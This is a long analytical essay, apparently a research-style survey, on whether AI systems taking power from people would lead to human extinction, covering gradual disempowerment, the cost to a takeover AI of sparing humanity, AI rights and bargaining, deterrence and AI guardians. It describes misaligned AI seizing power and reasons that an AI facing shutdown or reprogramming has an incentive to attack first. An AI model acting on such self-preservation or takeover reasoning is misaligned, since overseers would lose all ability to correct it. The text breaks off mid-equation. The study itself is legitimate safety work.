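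Payments from the state have a similar weakness. Once citizens live on government money and no longer supply the taxes, they depend on the state but have little leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics. The policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* (2025), likewise separates the question of how people without jobs would get money from that of how they would have any power.

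Drago and Laine doubt that the payments would last. Their term "intelligence curse" refers to the loss of any incentive to invest in people once states and companies earn their money from AI. It is modeled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained very poor.

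Drago and Laine, citing the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, say the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Drones and AI surveillance could make revolt hopeless. Norway also shared its oil wealth, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil.

The comparison with oil states supports the claim that governments may neglect people they don't need. It is much weaker evidence that neglect would lead to extinction, since infant mortality fell by more than half even in Equatorial Guinea. But oil states are an imperfect guide to what AI might do, because they still need people as soldiers, officials and oil workers, and their rulers have no competing use for most of the farmland.

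### Losing every kind of influence at once

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts thinks that an AI able to make people unemployable would probably also beat them at the other ordinary ways of getting what they want, such as investments, alliances, persuasion and politics. Grace accepts that losing access to jobs alone would be a huge upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. However, Grace sees unemployment as only the most visible part of a wider loss of power, in which AI systems might ruin people by outcompeting them in all these ways without setting out to kill them.

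This challenges Davidson's reliance on capital, because someone who cannot compete with AI for a job may not be able to compete with it as an investor. But Grace also assumes that AI agents will want the wrong things, which Kulveit and colleagues do not need to assume. An AI that invested brilliantly and wanted its owner to prosper would make the owner richer, and Davidson expects people to use AI this way.

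In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thinks that well-behaved AI systems would not be enough to keep people safe. He argues that companies whose AI had to wait for human approval would lose to companies whose AI acted alone, so owners would hand over more and more decisions until owning an AI meant little. He considers it unlikely that people would survive for long after that. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom he quotes, observes that a lone individual would have almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against one person. Cowen doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude much either. Mowshowitz replies that the danger doesn't require collusion, since bidders at a land auction can leave the poorest with nothing while competing with one another.

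### What labour's falling share shows

Labour's share of income is a rough measure of how much an economy still pays for human work, and in the United States it has reached record lows. Hindustan Times reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 58% in 1970. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), stood at 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

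AI is only one possible reason for the fall in workers' share of income, which began in the 1970s. Economists also blame cheaper computers, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies. Part of the decline comes from accounting, because some highly paid partners in law and investment firms receive their pay as profits. AI may have contributed by taking over tasks that highly paid workers used to do. The AI construction boom has also raised profits at technology companies, which employ relatively few people.

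There is less evidence of how much work AI does. Goldman Sachs analysts suggested that AI could affect 25% of work hours, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), but this is an estimate of AI's potential, not its current use. They thought that AI might displace 6–7% of jobs during its adoption, and that new jobs would also appear. American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026.

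These figures are poor evidence about survival. American workers still receive over $16 trillion a year, about two and a half times what it would cost to keep all of humanity at the $2.15 line. Their share can also fall while their pay rises. If workers get 50 units out of 100 and later 60 out of 10,000, their share drops from 50% to 0.6%, but they are better off. Rising pay would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

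### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, and that if everyone faced destitution, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly objects that in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, setbacks reinforce one another without opposition, whereas real societies react to new technology with protest, organised opposition and conflict. Jason Draho of UBS, a Swiss bank, told the Wall Street Journal that political resistance would begin if workers' share of income kept falling sharply.

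Gradual disempowerment weakens people's means of resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if some soldiers refuse to shoot. A country that restricted AI by law might also fall behind one that did not. People would therefore have to act while they still had some leverage, when the economy might be booming and state payments generous. Davidson is right that a slow process is easier to study, but people could still recognise the danger too late to do much about it.

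Davidson also questions whether everyone would lose power. Most people plausibly could, but the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Only a few dozen people would then have to agree to change course. He guesses that if developers solved misalignment, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

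One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and that rivals would feel pressure to do the same. Kulveit adds that a government's AI systems might serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Davidson asks why that person would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Neither side has much evidence, because no institution has yet run on AI in this way. If Davidson is right, the more likely result is partial disenfranchisement, in which everyone else's survival could depend on the few people still in power.

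### From poverty to extinction

The least supported step in the argument is from mass poverty to human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say little about it. They reason that people need a substantial part of the world's resources to flourish, so a permanent and worldwide loss of power "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

High prices alone are unlikely to kill everyone, because the cost of keeping the survivors alive falls as their number falls. Keeping eight billion people at the poverty line costs $6.3 trillion a year, but keeping a million there costs $785 million, which is about 0.002% of American income today and which one rich family could pay. The last million people would starve in this way only if prices rose enormously or nobody with money cared.

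Property rights are a further obstacle to the argument. If the law still protects ownership, people who own farmland or shares in AI companies can feed themselves, however poor everyone else becomes. If the law collapses, a high price no longer stops anyone from planting an empty field, so someone or something has to keep people off it by force. This is possible, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who suggest that people might become too weak to defend their property against AI. But then force kills people, and the argument depends on the aims of whoever controls that force, as it does in a takeover.

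Another route to extinction does not depend on prices. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks companies could gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy with no people in it. That economy might then kill people through pollution, resource depletion or war. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe automated companies that trade mostly with one another, so they have no workers or customers whose deaths would cost them money. Severe enough pollution would also reach rich people and self-sufficient farmers, and would not ease as the population fell.

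The machines would first have to manage without human labour. The researcher known as davidad, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away but extinction 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult. Until robots can mine, build and repair everything themselves, an economy that poisoned its human workers would soon break down.

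## The view that people could lose control and still survive

Once machines can run an economy by themselves, being useful no longer protects people. They might still survive if sparing them took very little of an AI's resources. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which estimates about a one in four chance of extinction after an AI takeover. He accepts that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would let them die, but thinks a very weak reason could be enough to save them.

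### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt imagines misaligned AI systems that have seized effectively all power and are expanding their industry. Unrestrained expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. To keep people alive, the AI would have to delay its expansion. It could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt expects the delay to be probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year.

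A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding, so some galaxies are always passing beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. The share of resources lost is roughly

*c* ≈ *d* / *T*,

where *d* is the length of the delay and *T* is the time the reachable universe would take to shrink to nothing at its present rate. If *T* is 10 billion years (a round figure for illustration), a year's delay costs one part in 10 billion, and a month's delay costs about one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt's own estimate is well under one part in a billion.

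An AI would give up little else by sparing humans. Christiano calls the energy it could get by burning plants and animals a rounding error. He responds to Soares's worry about a rival AI by saying that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Another commenter adds that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources.

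An AI could keep people alive in more or less generous ways. The way that uses the fewest resources is to scan people's brains and keep only uploaded minds, which are digital copies run on a computer.

| What the AI keeps | What happens to people | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | They still have a habitable planet, and the AI does more of its building in space | Probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources |
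| People in shelters | They live indoors while industry wrecks the environment outside | Less than keeping the Earth; probably under a month's delay |
| Uploaded minds | Their bodies die and computers run the copies | Perhaps a trillionth, possibly less |

In the comments on his post, Greenblatt estimated that preserving the Earth would probably cause a delay of less than a year. He thought keeping people in shelters might take anywhere from the same resources as uploading them to a thousand times more, since the AI would have to round people up either way.

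Greenblatt calls his notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative. But even if the estimate of a billionth were a thousand times too low, sparing people would take only a millionth of the AI's resources. The argument depends more on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted only to cover the Earth with computers would have to give up a large part of everything it valued to spare people. The boundless goals that make a takeover more likely also make sparing people a relatively small sacrifice, as long as the AI is patient.

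### Why a very small preference could be enough

If killing people would gain an AI only a billionth of its resources, it will spare them as long as it is willing to give up slightly more than that to keep them alive. Christiano points out that people care this much about many things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in. These examples don't show that an AI would care about people even slightly. And if an AI slightly preferred people to die, that preference would be just as decisive.

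Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not necessarily spare humanity just because doing so would take very little of its resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.000000045%. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not send someone that amount just because they asked.

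One reason for Arnault to refuse is that anyone could ask for the same amount. Giving $77.18 to each of eight billion people would cost about $617 billion, more than three times his fortune. An AI would have only one humanity to spare, so it could do so without committing itself to billions of similar gifts. Yudkowsky is still right that being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it, and Christiano's argument works only if the AI has some reason to spare humanity.

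Even an AI with a slight preference for human survival might let people die. Greenblatt gives three ways this could happen:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay cost it far more than a millionth of what it valued. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.
- Several AI systems might be racing one another, as in the war Christiano describes, so that none could afford the delay.
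- The AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are very bad at tiny, cheap tasks that have nothing to do with their main work, and saving humanity might be a task of this kind.

These cases all concern industrial expansion after a takeover. A slight preference would also do little to stop a weak AI from killing people to make sure its takeover succeeds.

### Whether slight caring means giving up a slight share

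A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. If sparing the Earth meant giving up a billionth of the reachable universe, the AI might lose an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that it could use for something it liked more.

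The disagreement is about two kinds of preference. An AI with the first kind will give up some fixed share, *s*, of whatever it has. It spares people if

*s* > *c*,

where *c* is again the share of resources that sparing them costs. An AI with the second kind places a fixed value on human survival, equal to that of *v* stars. If it can reach *N* stars, it spares people only if

*v* > *cN*.

The larger the universe, the harder it is to meet the second condition. Another commenter under Greenblatt's post offers, as an example of an AI that would spare people, one that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would cancel the gain from eight million stars. But if the AI could reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and sparing people meant giving up a billionth of those stars, it would kill everyone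 to gain the hundred billion stars. It would do the same for a trillionth, which is still a hundred million stars.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a small share of resources, which he considers a natural way to care. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when they would give up so little by leaving them alone. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people who already existed. The critic still thought that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, were more likely to care only about the final arrangement.

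Greenblatt's reply shows that the first kind of preference is possible, since many people seem to have something like it. It also means that the tiny fractions matter less than they first appear to. They matter a great deal to an AI that thinks in shares, but hardly at all to one that puts a fixed value on human survival. An AI with a firm rule against killing would spare people even if the fractions were much larger.

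The critic also doubted that a slight preference would survive a long project. An AI might choose to save the Earth if someone asked it once, but doing so would take many steps, and at each one it could switch to something it preferred. If it had an 80% chance of carrying on at each of 20 steps, it would finish only about 1% of the time. This argument depends on the AI wavering at each step, and an AI that plans well might not waver.

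### Payment and trade

An AI that cared nothing for people might keep them alive if others offered it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that it might meet aliens who valued humanity's survival and would trade for it. He also mentions acausal trade, in which an AI does a favour for distant beings it can never contact because it expects beings who reason similarly to do the same. Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly sell stored copies of people's brains to aliens, but he would still count what happened to the people as death. The protection would also fail if no such trading partners existed, or if they had better uses for their resources.

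People might also survive by trading with AI systems. Bales observes that a country can benefit from another's labour through war or trade, and that trade is often better because wars are expensive and the attacker may lose. The same could be true for an AI system, because if it attacked people, they might fight back with AI systems of their own or ally with its rivals.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this kind of peace difficult. AI systems are property, so a company can switch off or reprogram one that has the wrong goals. A capable AI with such goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who know this have a reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs:

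| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

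Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could gain by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose if it broke the law.

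The model ignores discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that holds only for a patient agent. If each exchange is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would do better to attack, however long the trade could have continued.

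Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle behind Epoch AI's view that people would still find paid work. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers but was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because using robots would take chips away from the search.

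If the AI were short of energy instead, hiring people would be a bad deal, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Their proposal would also fail if the AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, or had no shortages. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, and that a very capable one might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help only if it built them before taking the energy people were using.

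There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involve people trading with people, whose abilities are similar. Bales cites a finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many countries can make it more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. Similarly, AI systems that could trade with each other would not depend much on people.

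The proposal is mainly a way to prevent a violent takeover. People could still lose their influence gradually as AI systems grew rich through lawful trade. Trade would protect people only while it was worth more to the AI systems than people's land and energy.

### The threat of retaliation

Bales gives two reasons why AI systems might leave the Earth to people while taking the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might care a little about human flourishing and autonomy. Or people might have what Bales calls second-strike capabilities, which are very destructive weapons that could survive a first attack and be used in reply. Even a selfish AI might then decide that taking the Earth was not worth the risk.

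People would not need an even chance of winning. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning what is left. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both do better with any peaceful split that gives them more than that. Now suppose that the AI is 99.9% likely to win a war over the Earth and that the war would destroy only 0.1% of the planet's resources. The AI can expect

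0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

from fighting, so it would still do better to let people keep anything up to about 0.2%. That share of the Earth's land is roughly the area of Italy. It would not feed eight billion people, but it could support many millions. A feeble threat might therefore prevent extinction, even though it could not preserve much human influence.

A peaceful split has to last, however. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that rapid increases in AI capabilities would make it hard for either side to strike a credible bargain. An AI might accept a deal this year and have no reason to keep it next year, once it had found a way to disable the weapons. People who expected this might fight while they still could. Goldstein also expects both sides to struggle to judge who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

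Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might build a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if it took over. The idea comes from a Russian system for launching nuclear weapons if the country's leaders died. A dead hand would work only if the AI couldn't switch it off, and using it could also destroy what the survivors needed to live. Any such threat gives an AI a reason to disarm people or kill them at the first safe opportunity. People who had already lost their influence might not control any weapons.

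Distance would also weaken the threat, because losing the whole solar system would matter little to an AI with a civilisation spread across the galaxy. But such an AI would have little to gain by taking the Earth, so even a small risk might deter it until it could easily remove that risk.

### Relying on law

Law might protect people who had nothing to sell and no way to retaliate. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees mostly need low prices and protection from theft, not locals who share their values or want their skills. Hanson thinks people could likewise live comfortably among robots with strange values if the robots respected property rights. He thinks such a world should be rich enough for even a modest income to buy a lot.

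Robots might respect human property because they would need the same rules to deal with one another. If they took everything people owned, any robot with property might worry that it would be next. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson therefore recommends that people and AI systems live among each other and share the institutions that keep the peace, so that many alliances include both. He does not claim that people have nothing to fear from robots.

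A historical case in Salib and Goldstein partly supports this. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. Lenders could not recover loans from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing a vulnerable group damaged everyone's trade, as Hanson's argument would suggest, but the Inquisition did it anyway.

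AI systems might also find it easy to exclude people from the law. If they all knew that the law protected only AI systems, they could take human property without making their own less secure. Retirees have protection beyond the law, since they can usually vote and have children and friends who work. People living among robots might have neither advantage. A commenter under Hanson's post also points out that shared law is unlikely to last if a single AI holds all the power, since it would have no equals to keep the peace with.

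Even a society of many AI systems might have less use for law than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement from the University of Oxford, explains that rules help people cope with limited memory, biases and difficulty coordinating large groups. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still need some way to settle disputes, but it could be one that gave people no rights.

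### What would count as survival

People could survive as a group of 10,000 in a shelter or as billions on an untouched Earth. In Bales's galaxy case, people can still govern themselves. In a shelter, they might depend on the AI for air and food, and have no say even in how many children they could have. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival would have reason to choose whichever arrangement satisfied it with the fewest resources. The argument that keeping people alive would take few resources therefore offers more hope for some human survival than for a good life on Earth.

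It is also unclear whether uploaded minds should count as survivors. Greenblatt defines extinction as an AI takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counts uploaded people as alive if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, but as dead if an AI uploaded them against their wishes. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes their preferences so much that they become extremely different people. Someone who thinks a human must have a living body would say that humanity had died out even if everyone had chosen to be uploaded.

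Soares is stricter than Greenblatt about what counts as survival in some of these cases. He thinks an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humanity, but expects it to build its own improved version. He compares this to people who preserve nature but redesign it to suit their tastes, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. He would say that such an AI had killed us, even if its creations looked and acted much like people.

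An AI could also cause extinction without killing anyone, by letting everybody live a comfortable life of normal length but preventing them from having children. One commenter under Soares's post, when estimating how many people AI would kill, excludes futures in which human civilisation ends after a normal lifespan. Humanity would still be extinct within about a century if no more children were born.

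## The view that giving up control could make extinction less likely

People could also die out while they are still in charge. They have built nuclear weapons and learned to alter viruses, and no authority can reliably stop every government or individual from misusing these technologies. A capable AI that cared about people might keep them safer than they keep themselves. In that case, losing influence would lower the risk of extinction, the opposite of what Bales expects.

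### How much of the danger comes from people

Human beings have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord uses this reasoning to argue that natural risks must be very small, and puts them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Human-made dangers have no such track record, because nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are less than a century old.

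Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, several of which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses, put almost all the danger on the human side:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
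| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. Supporters of an AI guardian can't count misaligned AI among the dangers it would remove, because the guardian itself might be misaligned. The other human-made risks add up to about 9%. The chance of extinction should be lower, because Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He also warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

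Engineered disease matters most among the known risks because somebody could design it to kill everyone. Natural selection favors a virus that kills its host only if killing helps the virus spread. War contributes mainly by making other disasters more likely. Ord thinks conflict between great powers adds more than one percentage point to the total risk, although he knows of no scientific account of how a nuclear war fought with current arsenals would cause extinction.

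Forecasters disagree widely about the size of these risks. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) gave about 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's medians for disease. Biology experts put the chance of extinction at 1% from engineered pathogens and 0.01% from natural ones, while superforecasters put it at 0.01% and 0.0018%. Both groups thought engineered pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, but the experts' estimate for engineered pathogens was a hundred times higher. Their records don't show which group is more reliable, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*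 found them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after his book, Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He also expected AI language models to help more people engineer pathogens. If he is right, keeping humans in control becomes more dangerous as AI improves, even if AI systems always obey.

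### Why a single decision-maker might help

Two rival states may each build a weapon that both would prefer not to exist, because neither trusts the other to hold back. An authority above them could forbid the weapon and inspect for it. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom suggests that such a machine might be almost unnoticeable in daily life, enforcing a few conditions such as security while people managed the rest. People could then keep a good deal of influence, though not over whether to build forbidden weapons.

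Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives another reason to want such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, governments could have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it, and nobody could have confiscated every piece of glass.

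The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing can reliably stop states from committing them. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5% or 10%, since the few who remained could be enough to use it.

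Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global government. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict on such surveillance. He also counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, which is far short of extinction. And a human world government could do the policing and enforce the treaties, so the argument for a powerful central authority is not by itself an argument for putting AI in charge of it.

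In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be much better in every respect. He compares human decision-making in a world of superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But he is referring to AI that people have strong evidence is deeply aligned, and he gives no figure for how far it would reduce the risk of extinction. Whether his low opinion of people is fair also depends partly on how human leaders have handled past crises.

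### When a handover would pay off

A guardian that made every later century safer could still be a bad bargain if installing it was dangerous. Let *h* be the risk of extinction per century while people stay in control, after any safeguards have had their effect. Let *m* be the one-off risk that handing over control kills everyone, and *g* the risk per century after a successful handover. The chance of surviving for *n* centuries is

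(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> if people keep control, and

(1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> if they hand it over.

For illustration, let *h* be 5%, *m* 20% and *g* 0.5%. After one century, people have a 95% chance of having survived if they kept control, but only about 80% if they handed it over. After ten centuries the figures are 60% and 76%. The two are equal when

*n* = ln(1/(1 − *m*)) ÷ ln((1 − *g*)/(1 − *h*)),

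which comes to about 4.8 centuries. People alive at the handover would bear most of the danger, while the benefit would go to descendants born hundreds of years later.

The result depends heavily on *m*:

| One-off risk, *m* | Time until handover comes out ahead | Chance of surviving five centuries after handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 years | 97% |
| 5% | 110 years | 93% |
| 20% | 480 years | 78% |
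| 50% | 1,500 years | 49% |
| 90% | 5,000 years | 10% |

With human control, the chance of surviving five centuries is 77% in every row.

All these inputs are invented. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for AI combined a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that people would then fail to stay in charge of their future. The 20% is comparable to *m*, but it includes bad outcomes in which people survive, and he was not considering a deliberate handover. MIRI's research leaders would choose something near the bottom row.

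A lower *h* also weakens the case for handover. Someone who trusts the superforecasters might set *h* at 1%. With *m* still at 20%, handover would then lower the cumulative risk of extinction only after about 4,400 years.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The formula assumes that people remain equally dangerous to themselves in every century. Ord thinks the present period of high risk can last only a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. Suppose they made treaties and controlled dangerous research, and after two centuries the risk fell from 5% to 0.5% per century. They would have run a total risk of about 10% to become as safe as they would have been under the AI, whereas handing over control would have carried a 20% risk. The total risk would therefore always be higher with handover. With these figures, handover is worthwhile only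 if the risk would otherwise stay at 5% per century for at least about five centuries.

They could also wait. If a century of research reduced *m* from 20% to below about 16%, handing over control after that century would give people a better chance than doing it immediately, even though they would face another century at 5% risk. Since a failed handover allows no second attempt, even modest progress in AI safety can justify a long delay.

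Supporters of an early handover can reply that a catastrophe could happen while people wait. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, while people might have as little as hours or days of warning before somebody misused a new technology. Competing companies and states may also keep building more powerful AI, whether or not anyone intends to put it in charge. Waiting is safer only if people can keep control in the meantime.

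Even a successful handover might go wrong later. Bostrom concedes that under a singleton, a single failure could affect everyone. A badly run country may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or copy a more successful neighbour. None of these would correct a bad singleton, and surveillance could make its rule permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, but they would have no protection if the singleton stopped being good.

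Giving an AI guardian a narrow task, such as preventing war, may not reduce the danger much. To stop every army from building a forbidden weapon, it would have to be stronger than all of them, and people would then have to trust it not to use that strength for anything else.

### Protection at another's discretion

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects even to an AI that would never harm anyone. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that the power to interfere in people's choices without having to respect their interests is domination, even if it is never used. Pets with kind owners are dominated in this sense, because they run and play only as long as their owners allow it.

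Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. A democratic government also has power over its citizens, but they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, whereas people could not overthrow a superintelligence. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its understanding of people's interests.

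This objection is difficult to meet without losing the protection. If people could overrule their guardian, they could do so to start a war. A guardian that could stop them would need the power to defy their wishes, which is the power Sparrow objects to.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that can't act against human interests would let this happen, but one that can would stop it. Luck prefers the second AI, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stopping them for the right reasons. He compares the AI's power to parents' power over their children, though he accepts that adults are not vulnerable as children are. He adds that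 Sparrow's reasoning would also imply that people should want God not to exist. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances. Avoiding extinction is an obvious reason to do so, since extinction would end human freedom too. His objection is therefore mostly about what people would give up for protection, and someone could accept all of it and still prefer domination to extinction. But it also bears on survival, because people who live at an AI's discretion are safe only while its goodwill lasts. In the formula, the chance that this goodwill ends makes *g* larger.

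### What this means for Bales's argument

The safeguard Bales describes would disappear only if, as he assumes, the AI systems taking over did not care about people. He also leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

If the new decision-makers cared about people, humanity would lose the same influence but keep the safeguard. If they were also better at preventing wars and epidemics, extinction would become less likely. Bales's argument therefore depends on both the loss of influence and the new decision-makers' lack of care. Influence still matters as a backup, because it lets people remove a ruler who comes to care less about them or proves to have poor judgement.

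His conclusion could still be right on average. Let *q* be the probability that the AI in charge cares enough about people to protect them. Suppose that the risk of extinction over a century is 1% under an AI that cares, 50% under one that doesn't, and 5% under human control. Losing influence then raises the risk unless

0.01*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) < 0.05,

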